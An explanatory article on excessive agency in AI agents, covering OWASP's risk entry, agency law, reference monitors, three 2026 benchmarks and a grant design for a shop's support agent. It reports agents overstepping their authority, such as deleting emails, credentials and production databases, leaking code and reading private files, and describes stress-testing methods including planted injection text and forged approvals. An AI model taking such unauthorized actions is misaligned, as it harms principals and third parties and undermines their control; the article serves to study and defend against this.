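# Excessive agency in AI agents: granting authority, checking each action and containing an agent that oversteps

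## What it means for an agent to exceed its authority

In computer security, an AI agent has excessive agency when it can do more than its task needs, or when it does more than its principal allowed. An agent here is a language model that software runs in a loop and whose output triggers actions such as sending a message, changing a file or paying an invoice. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The grant is the authority the principal gives the agent for a task, including limits and an expiry, and its scope is the set of actions, objects and amounts it covers.

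Long before language models, courts had to decide what follows when someone acting for another person goes too far, and by the 1970s computer scientists were working out how to keep a program on a shared machine from doing more than it should. People now often grant authority in a sentence or two of ordinary English, which is new. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) begin *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* with a small example. Emily asks her agent to look through her work inbox and suggest which messages she could archive or delete. The agent returns a list of suggestions, but by then it has also archived some threads and deleted a few emails without asking her. Emily checks and finds that the deleted messages were promotions and she has lost nothing of value, but she had asked only for suggestions.

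### From a proposal to an effect

A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, carries out actions such as deleting an email. The harness also supplies the model with its tools, instructions and memory.

When the agent deletes one of Emily's messages, the harness first assembles the model's input: her instruction, a list of mailbox tools with short descriptions, and any mail the agent has read so far. The model outputs a short piece of structured text, such as `delete_message(id=4471)`. This is only a proposal, and message 4471 is still in the inbox. The harness then parses the text, finds the named tool and sends a request to the mail server with a credential, a key or token that identifies the account. The server checks the credential against its access rules and removes the message. Its reply is added to the model's input, and the model runs again to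 produce the next proposal. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, describes this cycle as repeated calls to a model in which earlier output grounds and directs later calls. The cycle stops when the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on steps or time. The full record of the run, from instruction to last action, is called its trajectory.

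The action boundary is the point in that sequence where a proposed action is about to take effect outside the agent. Here it falls between the harness and the mail server. A bad proposal stopped before the boundary wastes a little computing time, but one that crosses it may result in the loss of a message or a customer database. Reading is also an action, since whatever the agent reads enters the model's input and may appear in a later email.

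In Emily's case, the mail server correctly checked that the credential allowed deletion. The request didn't show that Emily had asked only for suggestions, so a check that takes her instruction into account has to happen elsewhere. The software that does this is usually called the control plane. It runs outside the agent, holds the rules, decides on actions and changes the agent's authority. In its simplest form, it has a store of rules and grants, a decision point that allows or refuses each proposed action, and an enforcement point that lets the action through or stops it. With a control plane in place, the enforcement point would hold `delete_message(id=4471)` and pass it to the decision point, which would look up Emily's grant, find that it covers reading and suggesting but not deleting, and refuse. The model would then receive the refusal as the result of its tool call and continue.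 The control plane can also restrict an agent that has begun to overstep, because it can change the agent's authority during a run.

### Three conditions under one name

People use "excessive agency" for at least three different conditions. To distinguish them, let *N* be the set of actions the task needs, *G* the scope of the grant, and *P* the agent's permissions, meaning what the technical system lets it do.

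The agent has surplus permission when *P* contains actions that are not in *N*. Emily's agent needs only to read mail, but its connection to her mailbox also lets it delete and send mail. The surplus exists even if the agent never deletes or sends anything. An administrator can find it before the agent's first run by reading the configuration.

An out-of-scope use of a permission is an action that lies in *P* but not in *G*, as when Emily's agent deletes the promotions. Such a use is an event, so reading the configuration won't reveal it. Someone has to compare the agent's trajectory with what the principal allowed.

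Unpermitted access is an action outside *P*, such as reading the mailbox of Emily's manager when no administrator has given the agent access to it. Because the system in some sense allows any action that the agent manages to take, *P* has to mean the permissions that the system's owners assigned to the agent, and not everything that a software fault or somebody else's credential makes possible. Unpermitted access is then an ordinary security breach in which the intruder is an agent.

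The three can occur separately. An agent with a great deal of surplus permission may do nothing wrong. An agent may also gain unpermitted access while doing what its principal asked. For example, Emily tells the agent to summarise a shared mailbox that she has no right to open, wrongly believing that the agent has access, and the agent gets in with a colleague's credential.

This distinction matters most when choosing a remedy. If Emily's administrator removes the delete permission, the surplus shrinks and the incident with the promotions cannot recur. Suppose instead that Emily asks the agent to delete promotions more than a year old, and it deletes last week's as well. The administrator cannot remove the delete permission, because the task requires it. Mail systems tend to set permissions by type of action (read, send, delete), but Emily's instruction depended on the age and type of message.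 Permissions are in general coarser than grants, so *P* will usually extend beyond *G* even after a careful administrator has trimmed it. Trimming permissions is worth doing, but another safeguard has to cover the surplus that remains.

Zhang and colleagues test agents for out-of-scope use. For each task they define an authorization contract, 𝒜 = (*I*, 𝒞, 𝒪), where *I* is the principal's instruction, 𝒞 is a set of completion criteria and 𝒪 is a set of actions outside the assignment. A trajectory completes the task if it satisfies at least one criterion in 𝒞, and is out of authorization if it contains at least one action in 𝒪. The two judgments are independent, so an agent can succeed and overstep in the same run. In one case, the principal asks for a diagnosis of a compilation error and allows the agent to consult a forum. The agent posts a reply containing sensitive code there through the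 principal's account, then reports the correct fix, so a test of task completion alone would pass the run.

Their sandbox deliberately leaves the forbidden action technically possible since, in their view, being able to delete files doesn't give an agent the authority to delete them. Agents took forbidden actions in roughly a fifth of the runs. The definition is limited in that 𝒪 lists only what went wrong in the documented case behind the task. An agent that oversteps in an unlisted way would pass, so membership in 𝒪 is a narrower test than being outside *G*.

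### OWASP's definition and its 2026 ranking

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance. Its 2025 entry defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions when a model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever caused the model to malfunction. The cause might be an error by a weak model or prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that the model reads.

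OWASP traces excessive agency to one or more of three root causes. Excessive functionality means that the agent's tools include functions the application does not need. For example, a developer who wants an agent to read documents may pick a third-party tool that can also modify and delete them, or a tool from an early trial may stay connected after the team has switched to a better one. Excessive permissions means that a tool has more access to other systems than it needs. A tool meant only to read data might connect to a database with an account that can also insert, update and delete records, or a tool that serves one user might log in with an account that can open every user's files. Excessive autonomy means that the application carries out high-impact actions without independent verification or approval, such as deleting a user's documents without asking the user to confirm.

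OWASP also uses a mailbox as its example. A personal assistant application summarises incoming mail, but the tool its developer chose can send mail too. A malicious message leads the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP gives one fix for each root cause: a tool that can only read mail, a login session with read-only access, and a rule that the user must review every draft and press "send". OWASP adds that logging and rate limits do not prevent excessive agency, but can limit the damage.

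All of this describes the set-up. Functions, permissions and missing approval steps exist before the agent has done anything, and two of the three root causes are essentially surplus permission. Autonomy fits less neatly, but it is also freedom that the developer left in the design. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app makers, likewise attributes the problem to unnecessary or overly permissive abilities that are too broad and poorly controlled. The forwarded mail in OWASP's example is an out-of-scope action that did harm, but it appears in the entry as a consequence of the surplus. The definition barely covers Emily's lost promotions, because it is about damaging actions and she suffered no damage that a security team would record.

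The 2026 edition keeps the definition and the three causes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). The advice now seems to focus more on individual actions. Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide by a company that sells testing for agents, describes a recommendation to send privileged calls through a deterministic policy engine, which returns the same ruling for the same input, and to have it check intent and arguments again at execution. Unlike a list of permitted functions, a check on arguments could distinguish last week's promotions from last year's.

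Excessive agency also rose in the ranking, from eighth in the 2023 list to sixth in the 2025 list and third in the edition that OWASP (2026) released on 3 August, behind prompt injection and the disclosure of sensitive information. Earlier editions relied on practitioners' votes alone, but for this one, according to OWASP's announcement (2026), the project tested that expertise against thousands of real incidents. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told the security company ReversingLabs (2026) that there were 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, of which 6,639 had enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort. Votes still counted for 75% of the ranking and incidents for 25%. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) quotes the project leaders as explaining that "one noisy year of data does not get to overturn the judgment" of practitioners.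 The incident data could still move an entry by a tier where it differed sharply from the votes.

Experts and the record agreed on excessive agency, and the project leaders say this is why it moved up the list. It is a little unclear how strong the agreement is. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the agent-security company Zenity, claims in OWASP's announcement that experts and the record agree most clearly on excessive agency, while Respan reports that OWASP has its highest confidence in the entry on sensitive information.

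The third-place ranking reflects a judgment of priority, not frequency. Incident databases contain only what people report and don't count the agents that ran without trouble. Priority and reported frequency can differ widely. For example, prompt injection would drop out of the top ten if risks were ranked by raw incident counts. The project leaders attribute its low count to the effort teams put into blocking it. They may be right, but the count could also be low because the risk is smaller than practitioners think, and the incident data alone can't show which explanation is correct.

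The list's project leaders say that it covers a model as a component inside an application, and that once the model becomes an actor with tools and memory, the risk belongs to a separate OWASP list for agentic applications. Excessive agency falls on the boundary between the two lists, and Respan reports that OWASP advises reading both.

Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the ranking. He told ReversingLabs that "the cure for excessive agency is more agency", meaning that a system can find and repair its own security gaps only if it is free to act on them. He also argues that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance, because the agent generates it afresh on every run. That is true, but a control plane only has to check one proposed action at a time, and an action such as `delete_message(id=4471)` is fully specified by the time it reaches the action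 boundary. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, which sells login and authorization software, says in the same article that permissions can be deterministic even when the model is not. Maccherone's concern about usefulness is harder to dismiss, because any refusal might stop work that the principal wanted.

### Authority without harm

Under agency law, an agent that exceeds its authority has done something wrong even if, like Emily, the person it acts for lost nothing. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American common law, defines agency as a relationship to which both people consent, in which the agent acts for the principal and under the principal's control. Section 8.09 gives the agent a duty to act only within the scope of its actual authority. An agent that oversteps breaches this duty whatever the outcome. A principal who has lost nothing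 may have little to claim in court, but has good reason to find another agent. Zhang and colleagues take their standard from this body of law. In their account, overstepping damages the relationship between principal and agent. The principal loses trust in the agent and a sense of control over it, and may have to answer to others for what it did.

The law also helps with acts that a grant doesn't mention. Actual authority extends beyond the principal's literal words to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objective, as the agent reasonably understands it. If Emily's agent opens unread messages to assess them, the server may mark them as read. She never mentioned that, but few people would call it overstepping. Deleting messages is different, because she could get her suggestions without it.

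The analogy with software fails in several ways, most basically because the Restatement's agent is a person who consents to the role. Under a comment to section 1.04, computer programs are instrumentalities of the people who use them and cannot be agents or principals. A program owes no duty, cannot pay damages and has no commission to forfeit. The prospect of such consequences does much to keep human agents within their authority, and a principal who uses software has to replace it with technical limits.

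The word "reasonably" is also hard to apply to a language model, because there is no settled test for what a model should have understood. For a human agent, a court can ask what a sensible person in the same position would have understood, because judge, principal and agent share much background knowledge about how offices and errands work. The question did not arise with conventional software, which set binary limits on each role, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but an instruction in natural language is ambiguous and depends on its context.

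The legal idea of ratification also fits AI agents poorly. In law, a principal can approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which gives the act the same effect as if it had been authorised from the start. Emily might well accept the loss of her promotional messages, but that gives her no reason to expect that the agent will stop at promotions next time. Even if she forgives the overstep, it is still evidence for anyone deciding whether to keep the agent running.

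### Four older principles

Least privilege is the rule that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it among eight design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). The rule directly addresses surplus permission, and most of OWASP's mitigations apply it to tools, functions and database accounts. It is meant to limit the damage from an accident or error without anyone having to predict what the error will be.

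Complete mediation, from the same paper, requires the system to check every access to every object for authority, including accesses that look routine and those during start-up, recovery or maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because authority may have changed since. If an agent makes hundreds of tool calls in a run, the principle implies that approval of the first call does not carry over to the rest. OWASP includes complete mediation among its mitigations and advises developers to put the authorization check in the downstream system, where the model does not decide whether an action is allowed.

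James Anderson described the component that does such checking, the reference monitor, in a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force. It stands between a system's subjects (users and the programs that run for them) and its objects (files, devices, other programs), and validates each reference from one to the other. Anderson required that nobody be able to tamper with the monitor, that the system invoke it on every reference, and that it be small enough to analyse and test in full. The decision point and enforcement point of a control plane derive from it. The size requirement is hard to meet if a second language model acts as the judge, because nobody can analyse a large model in full.

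A confused deputy is a program that holds authority from more than one source and uses the authority of one on behalf of another. Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 paper about a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a system directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the destination for some of the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote the billing information. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and nothing in the request showed whose authority it was using. An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its principal's credentials is in much the same position. Least privilege limits the damage such an agent can do, but a reference monitor that checks only the agent's own permissions will let the action through, as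 the mail server did with Emily's promotions. To catch it, the monitor must also check whom the agent is acting for and what that person allowed.

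## Measuring how often agents overstep

A monitor that looks up the grant behind every action takes effort to build, and it would be unnecessary if agents kept to their instructions without one. Three benchmarks published in 2026 tested whether they do, each using a set of standard tasks in a simulated environment. The agent can always finish its task without overstepping, but out-of-scope actions are also possible. No combination of model and harness completed a full set of tasks without overstepping. The rates of overstepping ranged from 0.2% to 57.2% and depended heavily on how the researchers chose the tasks and what they counted.

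### AuthorizationBench

Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark, AuthorizationBench, from 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instruction. They found the cases in news reports, online forums, policy documents and research papers, and wrote an authorization contract for each. They then changed the setting, the stakes or the source of pressure, one at a time, to produce another 242 tasks. The 286 tasks cover ten domains, including software development, healthcare and travel.

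Every task puts some pressure on the agent to overstep, and nothing the agent reads states where the boundary lies. Sometimes the pressure comes from the principal, whose instruction may be vague about where to stop or whose order from an earlier conversation may still seem to apply. It can also come from the surroundings, as when the proper procedure takes more steps than a shortcut, or when somebody with no authority over the task presents an out-of-scope action as urgent or kind. Of the 14 kinds of pressure, 12 are ordinary. The two malicious kinds are planted text that orders the forbidden action and a forged policy or approval that makes the grant look wider than it is.

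The mail servers, shops and code repositories in the sandbox are mock services with invented records. A separate language model plays the principal. It replies only when the agent contacts it, approves requests that are in scope, refuses the rest, and never adds unrequested warnings.

Zhang and colleagues ran four models at low and high reasoning effort in three harnesses, for a total of 24 configurations and 6,864 trajectories (286 per configuration). Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, judged each trajectory from the agent's messages and the recorded changes to files and services. A human annotator checked 100 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them on completion and 97 on authorization. In one of the three disagreements, the principal had asked the AI agent to send a booking agent some performance dates, and the AI agent also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The annotator thought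 this exceeded the request and the judging model did not, so even a written contract doesn't always settle what an agent is authorized to do.

Agents overstepped in 1,315 trajectories, or 19.2%. Across combinations of model, harness and effort, the rate ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, both at high effort in OpenAI's harness. Averages for the four models ranged from 15.4% to 23.7%, while those for the three harnesses differed by less than two percentage points. The harness made more difference for particular models. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

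A deployer cannot tell whether an agent oversteps by checking only whether it completes its tasks. Agents overstepped in 19.1% of the runs that completed the task and in 19.7% of those that did not (106 of 537). GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest average rate of overstepping and GLM 5.3 had the highest, although both finished about 95% of their tasks. In one of the failed runs, the principal asked Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a quarterly target in its workspace. The agent searched the home directory outside the workspace, read a private finance file there, and ran out of steps without finding an answer.

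Higher reasoning effort barely changed the overall rate, which was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 16.2% to 19.6%. Both changes were statistically significant when the researchers pooled the harnesses, though no single pairing of model and harness showed a significant change. Deployers therefore can't assume that paying for higher effort will make an agent safer.

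Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents are more careful when an overstep would do damage by comparing 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action caused direct harm. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs on the harmful versions and 20.8% on the harmless ones, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). The researchers call the rates similar, though a modest difference remains possible, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did overstep significantly less when harm would follow (17.9% against 24.4%). But the risk of harm clearly did not keep agents within scope. Across the whole benchmark, 481 of the 1,315 oversteps did no direct harm, so a test that counted only harmful oversteps would have missed more than a third of them.

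Another 87 pairs compared ordinary pressure with malicious injection. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressure, in 23.5% of runs compared with 17.6% (p = 0.002), and this held for all four models. These rates don't establish that prompt injection is the smaller risk, because the planted texts were fixed, whereas a real attacker can revise a text until it works and will aim for the most damaging action. Developers have also put much work into resisting injection, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a defence that only detects attacks would not stop an agent that takes a shortcut because the proper procedure is tedious.

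The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. In 24.3% of the 720 pairings of a configuration with a task, the agent overstepped at least once in three attempts. If attempts were independent and each had the overall 19.2% chance of an overstep, the figure would be 1 − 0.808³, or about 47%. The oversteps therefore seem to be concentrated in particular pairings. A deployer could find much of the problem in advance by running the intended tasks a few times. A single clean run is weaker evidence than several, because some pairings failed in only one or two of the three attempts.

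### Asking before acting

Agents in AuthorizationBench could send the principal a question at any time, and they did so before completing the task in 31.8% of runs. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked in 8.3% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 5 in 45.6%. Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs with such a question and 21.6% of the others. After adjustment for model, harness, reasoning effort and domain, the odds of overstepping were about 40% lower in runs with a question (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.75).

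This is only an association, because the researchers did not assign some agents to ask questions and others to stay silent. Agents may ask more often on tasks where the boundary is easier to notice. In 214 of the 313 runs that contained both a question and an overstep, the agent asked nothing until after its first overstep, when the principal could no longer prevent it. In the other 99, the agent asked something beforehand and overstepped anyway.

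Those 99 are 4.4% of the 2,248 runs in which the agent asked a question at any point. The comparison is biased in favour of asking, because an agent that oversteps on its second action has had little chance to ask first. The low figure therefore doesn't show that an early question nearly solves the problem.

The simulated principal is also nearly ideal, because it is always available, has one fixed intention and refuses every forbidden action the agent proposes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real people change their minds, are sometimes unavailable, tire of confirming actions and respond to how a request is framed. Approval prompts may therefore be less effective with real people.

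### Writing the limits into the prompt

Nothing the agent reads in AuthorizationBench states the boundary, so an obvious remedy is to write it down. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of doing so while building OverEager-Gen, a benchmark for agents that write and run code. In one scenario, the agent is asked to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, looks like rubbish but is the only copy of the credentials for a live system. A cautious agent would delete the two rubbish files and ask about the rest. Of the four products tested (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands), three deleted the credentials.

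This benchmark counts an action as overeager if the prompt did not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads a location that the scenario marks as sensitive. Overeager actions are identified by applying fixed rules to a record of commands, tool calls and file changes. The researchers switched off the products' confirmation prompts, so the results apply to agents acting without user confirmation.

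For 76 of the scenarios, Qu and colleagues wrote two prompts that were identical except for a block headed "Scope of consent". Claude Code running GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of these scenarios when the block was present and in 13 (17.1%) when it was absent. Claude Code also overstepped much more often without the block when running two other models, including Anthropic's own Sonnet 4.6.

| Model in Claude Code | Scope stated | Scope not stated |
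|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Qu and colleagues treat this mainly as a warning to benchmark designers. Designers want each task to have a clear boundary, and the easiest way to get one is to state it in the prompt. The agent can then check its actions against the text without having to work out what the user would want. A score of zero under those conditions is weak evidence of how the agent will behave when a user types one hurried line, as most users do.

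One block of text removed most or all of the measured oversteps, which is encouraging for deployers, but the effect is probably smaller in general. The researchers picked the 76 scenarios by hand for a pilot study and describe the result as an upper bound. Zero oversteps in 76 runs is also compatible with a true rate of nearly 5%. When they ran the pilot with a different random seed, Claude Code with MiniMax-M2.7 and no stated scope overstepped in 6.6% of scenarios, compared with 21.1% in the table.

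The main benchmark's 500 scenarios vary in how clearly they mark the boundary, as well as in prompt style, the number of distracting files and other features. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios that gave no boundary, 12.2% of those with a hint in a README file, and 11.8% of those that explicitly declared something out of scope. The rate fell as the boundary became clearer, as one would expect, but only by 2.6 points, which could easily be chance. The two results can both be right if an explicit limit helps a great deal in scenarios that depend on consent and very little in the rest.

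On this evidence, stating limits is worth doing because it takes little effort, but it doesn't enforce them. The statement becomes part of the model's input, together with the task and whatever else the agent reads, and nothing checks a proposed action against it before the action runs. In one run, an OpenHands agent whose prompt stated explicit limits deleted a file marked "do not delete", along with a database script that the scenario marked as critical for compliance.

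The fixed rules probably overcount somewhat. Two people reviewed a sample of 50 runs and found no overstep that the rules had missed, but they disagreed with 6 of the 25 that the rules had flagged. Nearly all the other results depend on the product. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of scenarios in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, and Qu and colleagues attribute such gaps to the fact that OpenHands tends to stop and ask before it continues. Their next benchmark casts doubt on that explanation as it stands.

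### Searching for scenarios that provoke oversteps

An agent that passes a fixed list of scenarios may have weaknesses that the list misses. *SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a program that searches for scenarios in which a given agent oversteps. Most of the team had also worked on OverEager-Gen. The program combines 24 categories of overstep, various ways of granting or withholding permission, ten templates for long coding jobs, and sets of starting files. This produced about 21,600 candidates. Removing near-duplicates left 3,914, and seven automatic checks reduced these to 1,000. One check requires that a cautious reference run triggers no violation, a moderate run triggers some and a reckless run triggers more.

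The program next uses Thompson sampling to choose which scenarios to run. It sorts them into 120 cells, one for each pairing of an overstep category with one of five ways of expressing permission. Each cell *c* has an unknown overstep rate θ_c, which the program models with a Beta(α_c, β_c) distribution, starting with α_c = β_c = 1. An overstep adds 1 to α_c and a clean run adds 1 to β_c. In each round, the program draws a random value from every cell's distribution and favours the cells with the highest values. These tend to be cells that have produced many oversteps, but they occasionally include a cell with few runs, whose wide distribution sometimes gives a high value. Because each of the 24 categories must receive at least 15 runs, the program can freely allocate only 140 of the 500 runs for each agent. Before a run, it also makes one or two small changes to the scenario that push the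 agent towards overstepping.

Agents overstepped in 19.51% of 10,000 runs across four harnesses and five models. Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex had the lowest rate, 4.8%, and OpenHands with GLM-5 had the highest, 57.2%. In one scenario, the task was only to migrate an old database to a new format. Agents in all four harnesses copied the live system's connection details into a file they wrote, although a reference to the stored setting would have been enough.

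The steering may have raised the average only slightly, since the overstep rate did not climb over the rounds. SNARE's broad definition of overstepping probably raised it more. It counts any unsolicited addition or deletion of a file, even one the user would have been happy to accept.

OpenHands had the lowest rate of overstepping in OverEager-Gen but the highest in SNARE, where it averaged 36.2%. With Sonnet 4.6, its rate was 1.1% in OverEager-Gen and 42.8% in SNARE. Qu and colleagues suggest that the broader definition and the steering account for the generally higher rates, and note that the two benchmarks also configured the products' auxiliary models differently. These differences don't explain why OpenHands moved from best to worst. In a third benchmark, AuthorizationBench, OpenHands was at 18.1% and the other two harnesses were at 19.7% and 19.6%. A buyer should test the exact combination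 of model, harness and settings that will go into service, rather than choose a product from any of these rankings.

### Why these are not rates for ordinary use

| Benchmark | Average rate | Range across configurations | What counts as an overstep |
|---|---|---|---|
| AuthorizationBench | 19.2% | 10.5% to 26.6% | An action listed as forbidden for the task |
| OverEager-Gen | 10.8% | 0.2% to 27.7% | A match with a fixed rule for the scenario |
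| SNARE | 19.5% | 4.8% to 57.2% | A rule match, or any unrequested file added or deleted |

The similar rates in AuthorizationBench and SNARE are a coincidence. The two used different tasks, mostly different models and different definitions. Across roughly the same 12 combinations of harness and model, the average rate was 22.1% in SNARE and 9.8% in OverEager-Gen. Some of the model versions differed, but a gap that large mostly reflects how each one measured overstepping.

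An overall rate is an average over kinds of task, *R* = Σ *w*ₖ*r*ₖ, where *w*ₖ is the share of tasks of kind *k* and *r*ₖ is how often the agent oversteps on them. In ordinary use, the shares depend on what people ask their agents to do, but a benchmark's designers set them, and all three teams deliberately chose situations in which an overstep was likely. Every task in AuthorizationBench is derived from a case where an agent had already overstepped. OverEager-Gen includes a scenario only if a reckless agent would break more rules in it than a cautious one, which excludes the many everyday requests that give an agent no opportunity to overstep. Qu and colleagues accordingly describe SNARE's figures as elicitation rates, meaning how often their method can bring the behaviour out. Zhang and colleagues are less careful when they write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go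 beyond what they authorized, because this holds only for a user whose tasks resemble the benchmark's.

Suppose one office task in twenty contains a temptation like those AuthorizationBench simulates, and the agent never oversteps on the other nineteen. It would overstep on 0.05 × 19.2%, or just under 1%, of all tasks. An office that gives its agents 200 tasks a day would still see about two oversteps daily. The one-in-twenty share is invented, and the benchmarks can't be used to estimate the real one.

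The true rate could also be higher than such a calculation suggests. AuthorizationBench counts only the forbidden actions on its list and limits each run to five minutes and 35 turns. Agents that work for days, carry instructions from one session to the next or delegate to other agents have more opportunities to overstep, and none of the benchmarks covers them well. Comparisons within a benchmark are more reliable than its average because they hold most of the task fixed. For example, ordinary pressure produced more oversteps than injected text on closely matched tasks, and that result doesn't depend on how common either is in office work.

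### What the incident record adds

Public incident records involve real people and real losses, unlike sandbox tests. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents from two repositories, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC Repository, and sorts them into 12 types of failure. An incident can belong to several types. The most common type, found in 261 incidents, was the boundary violation, in which the agent reaches further or does more than the user understood they had delegated.

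Their definition of an agent is wider than the one used here. In 170 of the 261 incidents, a person was involved at every step, as when a student asked an image tool for a more professional portrait and it lightened her skin. In the other 91, the system took the lead, which is closer to an agent acting on authority it has been granted. A journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member, who had never dealt with the agent or its user, from a waiting list and could not restore the place.

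Larger losses followed the same pattern. Replit's coding agent deleted a company's production database even though the founder had explicitly frozen changes. At the software company PocketOS, a coding agent on a routine job deleted the production database and its backups in about nine seconds. Wang and colleagues found 60 incidents in which somebody could see the failure but had no real chance to stop it, and in 54 of these the agent was working with high autonomy. Having a person monitor the agent is a poor safeguard when it can delete data and backups within seconds.

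Like the incident data behind OWASP's ranking, these counts can't supply the missing rate. Wang and colleagues say their figures describe the public record, not how common each failure is. The record probably over-represents severe cases, consumer products and stories in English. Emily's deleted promotions would never reach a database of incidents, and organisations rarely publish failures they catch themselves. The count is incomplete even within the two repositories. When the researchers checked a sample of 280 records their search had left out, they found 23 that belonged in the collection.

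Wang and colleagues argue that how an agent fails depends less on the model than on the configuration, especially how much the agent does between points of human involvement. In the egg purchase, for example, an Operator that could only report prices would have returned a list, no matter how its model interpreted the request. The argument also fits the benchmarks, where the same model behaved differently in different harnesses.

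## Writing the grant and handing it to the agent

Somebody has to set an agent's limits before the run begins, by writing a grant whose limits software can check and then giving the agent credentials that permit only what the grant allows.

The example is a shop's support agent that reads complaints, looks up orders, pays small refunds and writes back to customers. Its principal is the shop, not the customers, although they will ask it for things all day.

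### From a job to a list of limits

The shop writes down what the job needs before anyone looks at the available tools. The agent must read the open ticket and the orders of the customer who opened it, refund money, and message that customer.

Next, the shop removes tools. Its staff use a ticket system, an order database, a payment service, a mail program, a web browser and a command line. The agent doesn't get the browser or the command line, because its job doesn't require them. OWASP advises developers to avoid such open-ended tools where a narrower one will do, because they allow so many undesirable actions. A command line could also let the agent reach the order database in a way that the other limits don't cover.

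The remaining tools have functions that the job doesn't need. The payment service can issue refunds, charge cards and change the shop's bank details, but the agent is allowed only to issue refunds. The agent can read orders but not edit them, and send mail but not search the shop's mailbox.

The shop then lets the agent see only the orders of the customer in the open ticket, and refund up to $50 per order. The cap has to apply to the total refunded on each order, or the agent could refund $50 on the same order ten times.

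The grant also caps refunds at $500 a day, lets the agent message only the customer in the ticket, and expires after eight hours. The daily cap limits the loss when the agent repeats the same mistake all day. If it accepts every complaint, it can pay ten full refunds before it has to stop, so the shop should set the cap at an amount it could bear to lose before anyone notices.

Finally, the shop names the actions that always need a person's approval. In this case, they are refunds above $50 and refunds to a card other than the one the customer paid with.

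| Action | Limit |
|---|---|
| Read a ticket | The open ticket only |
| Read orders | Only those of the customer in the open ticket |
| Refund | Same customer, up to $50 per order and $500 a day |
| Send a message | To the same customer only |
| Ask the supervisor | Refunds above $50, or to a different card |
| Anything else | Refuse |
| Expiry | Eight hours after the shop issues the grant |

Several of these limits refer to records, and they work only if the agent cannot change those records. If it could edit a customer's email address, it could email anyone while obeying the rule about recipients. If it could create tickets, it could choose whose orders to refund.

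The daily total has a similar weakness. The shop must count refunds in its own payment records, because a count kept with the grant would reset to zero at every renewal, and a second copy of the agent would get its own $500. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and found that the two main gaps in current practice are limits on the combined effect of many actions and enforcement at run time.

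Permission to read something also doesn't include permission to pass it on. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) makes this point about agents that send their data to an outside service for processing. If the support agent uses an online translator for a complaint written in Portuguese, the translation company receives the complaint. The grant above doesn't allow this, so a shop with Portuguese customers would have to add that permission.

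Even a careful grant only limits what the agent may do, and the agent must still use judgment within those limits. If the shop overcharged a customer by $12 and the agent refunds $50, the refund is within scope but wrong. The shop could catch some of these errors with a rule that no refund may exceed the price paid, but the order database doesn't record whether a complaint is honest.

Cuneo, Chun and Khanna (2026), in *AI-GRACE*, propose a comparable document for large organisations, an "operating envelope" that sets out the permitted actions and the conditions for referring a case to a person. They base it on the organisation's objectives, legal duties and risks, and accept that the agent may need to have less independence than its owner wanted. So far they have applied the method only to a fictional bank, and they say its effect on real deployment decisions still needs testing.

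### Turning a request into limits

Emily asks her agent for something different each time, so she cannot write one grant and reissue it every morning as the shop can. "Delete my old promotions" contains two limits, but software cannot check either until somebody decides what counts as a promotion and how old it must be.

IT help desks had to turn plain-language requests into access rules before anyone had to do it for agents. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) translates messages such as "I need to access our gitlab" into machine-readable rules. Each message has to yield an intended effect (permit or deny) and the set of access requests it applies to. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes the same translation for agents, because plain-language instructions can be misstated, are open to prompt injection and are hard to audit. It separates task scoping,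 which covers the actions an agent may perform, from resource scoping, which covers what it may reach. Resources are usually easier to limit, because a company can list its databases but would struggle to list everything an agent might do.

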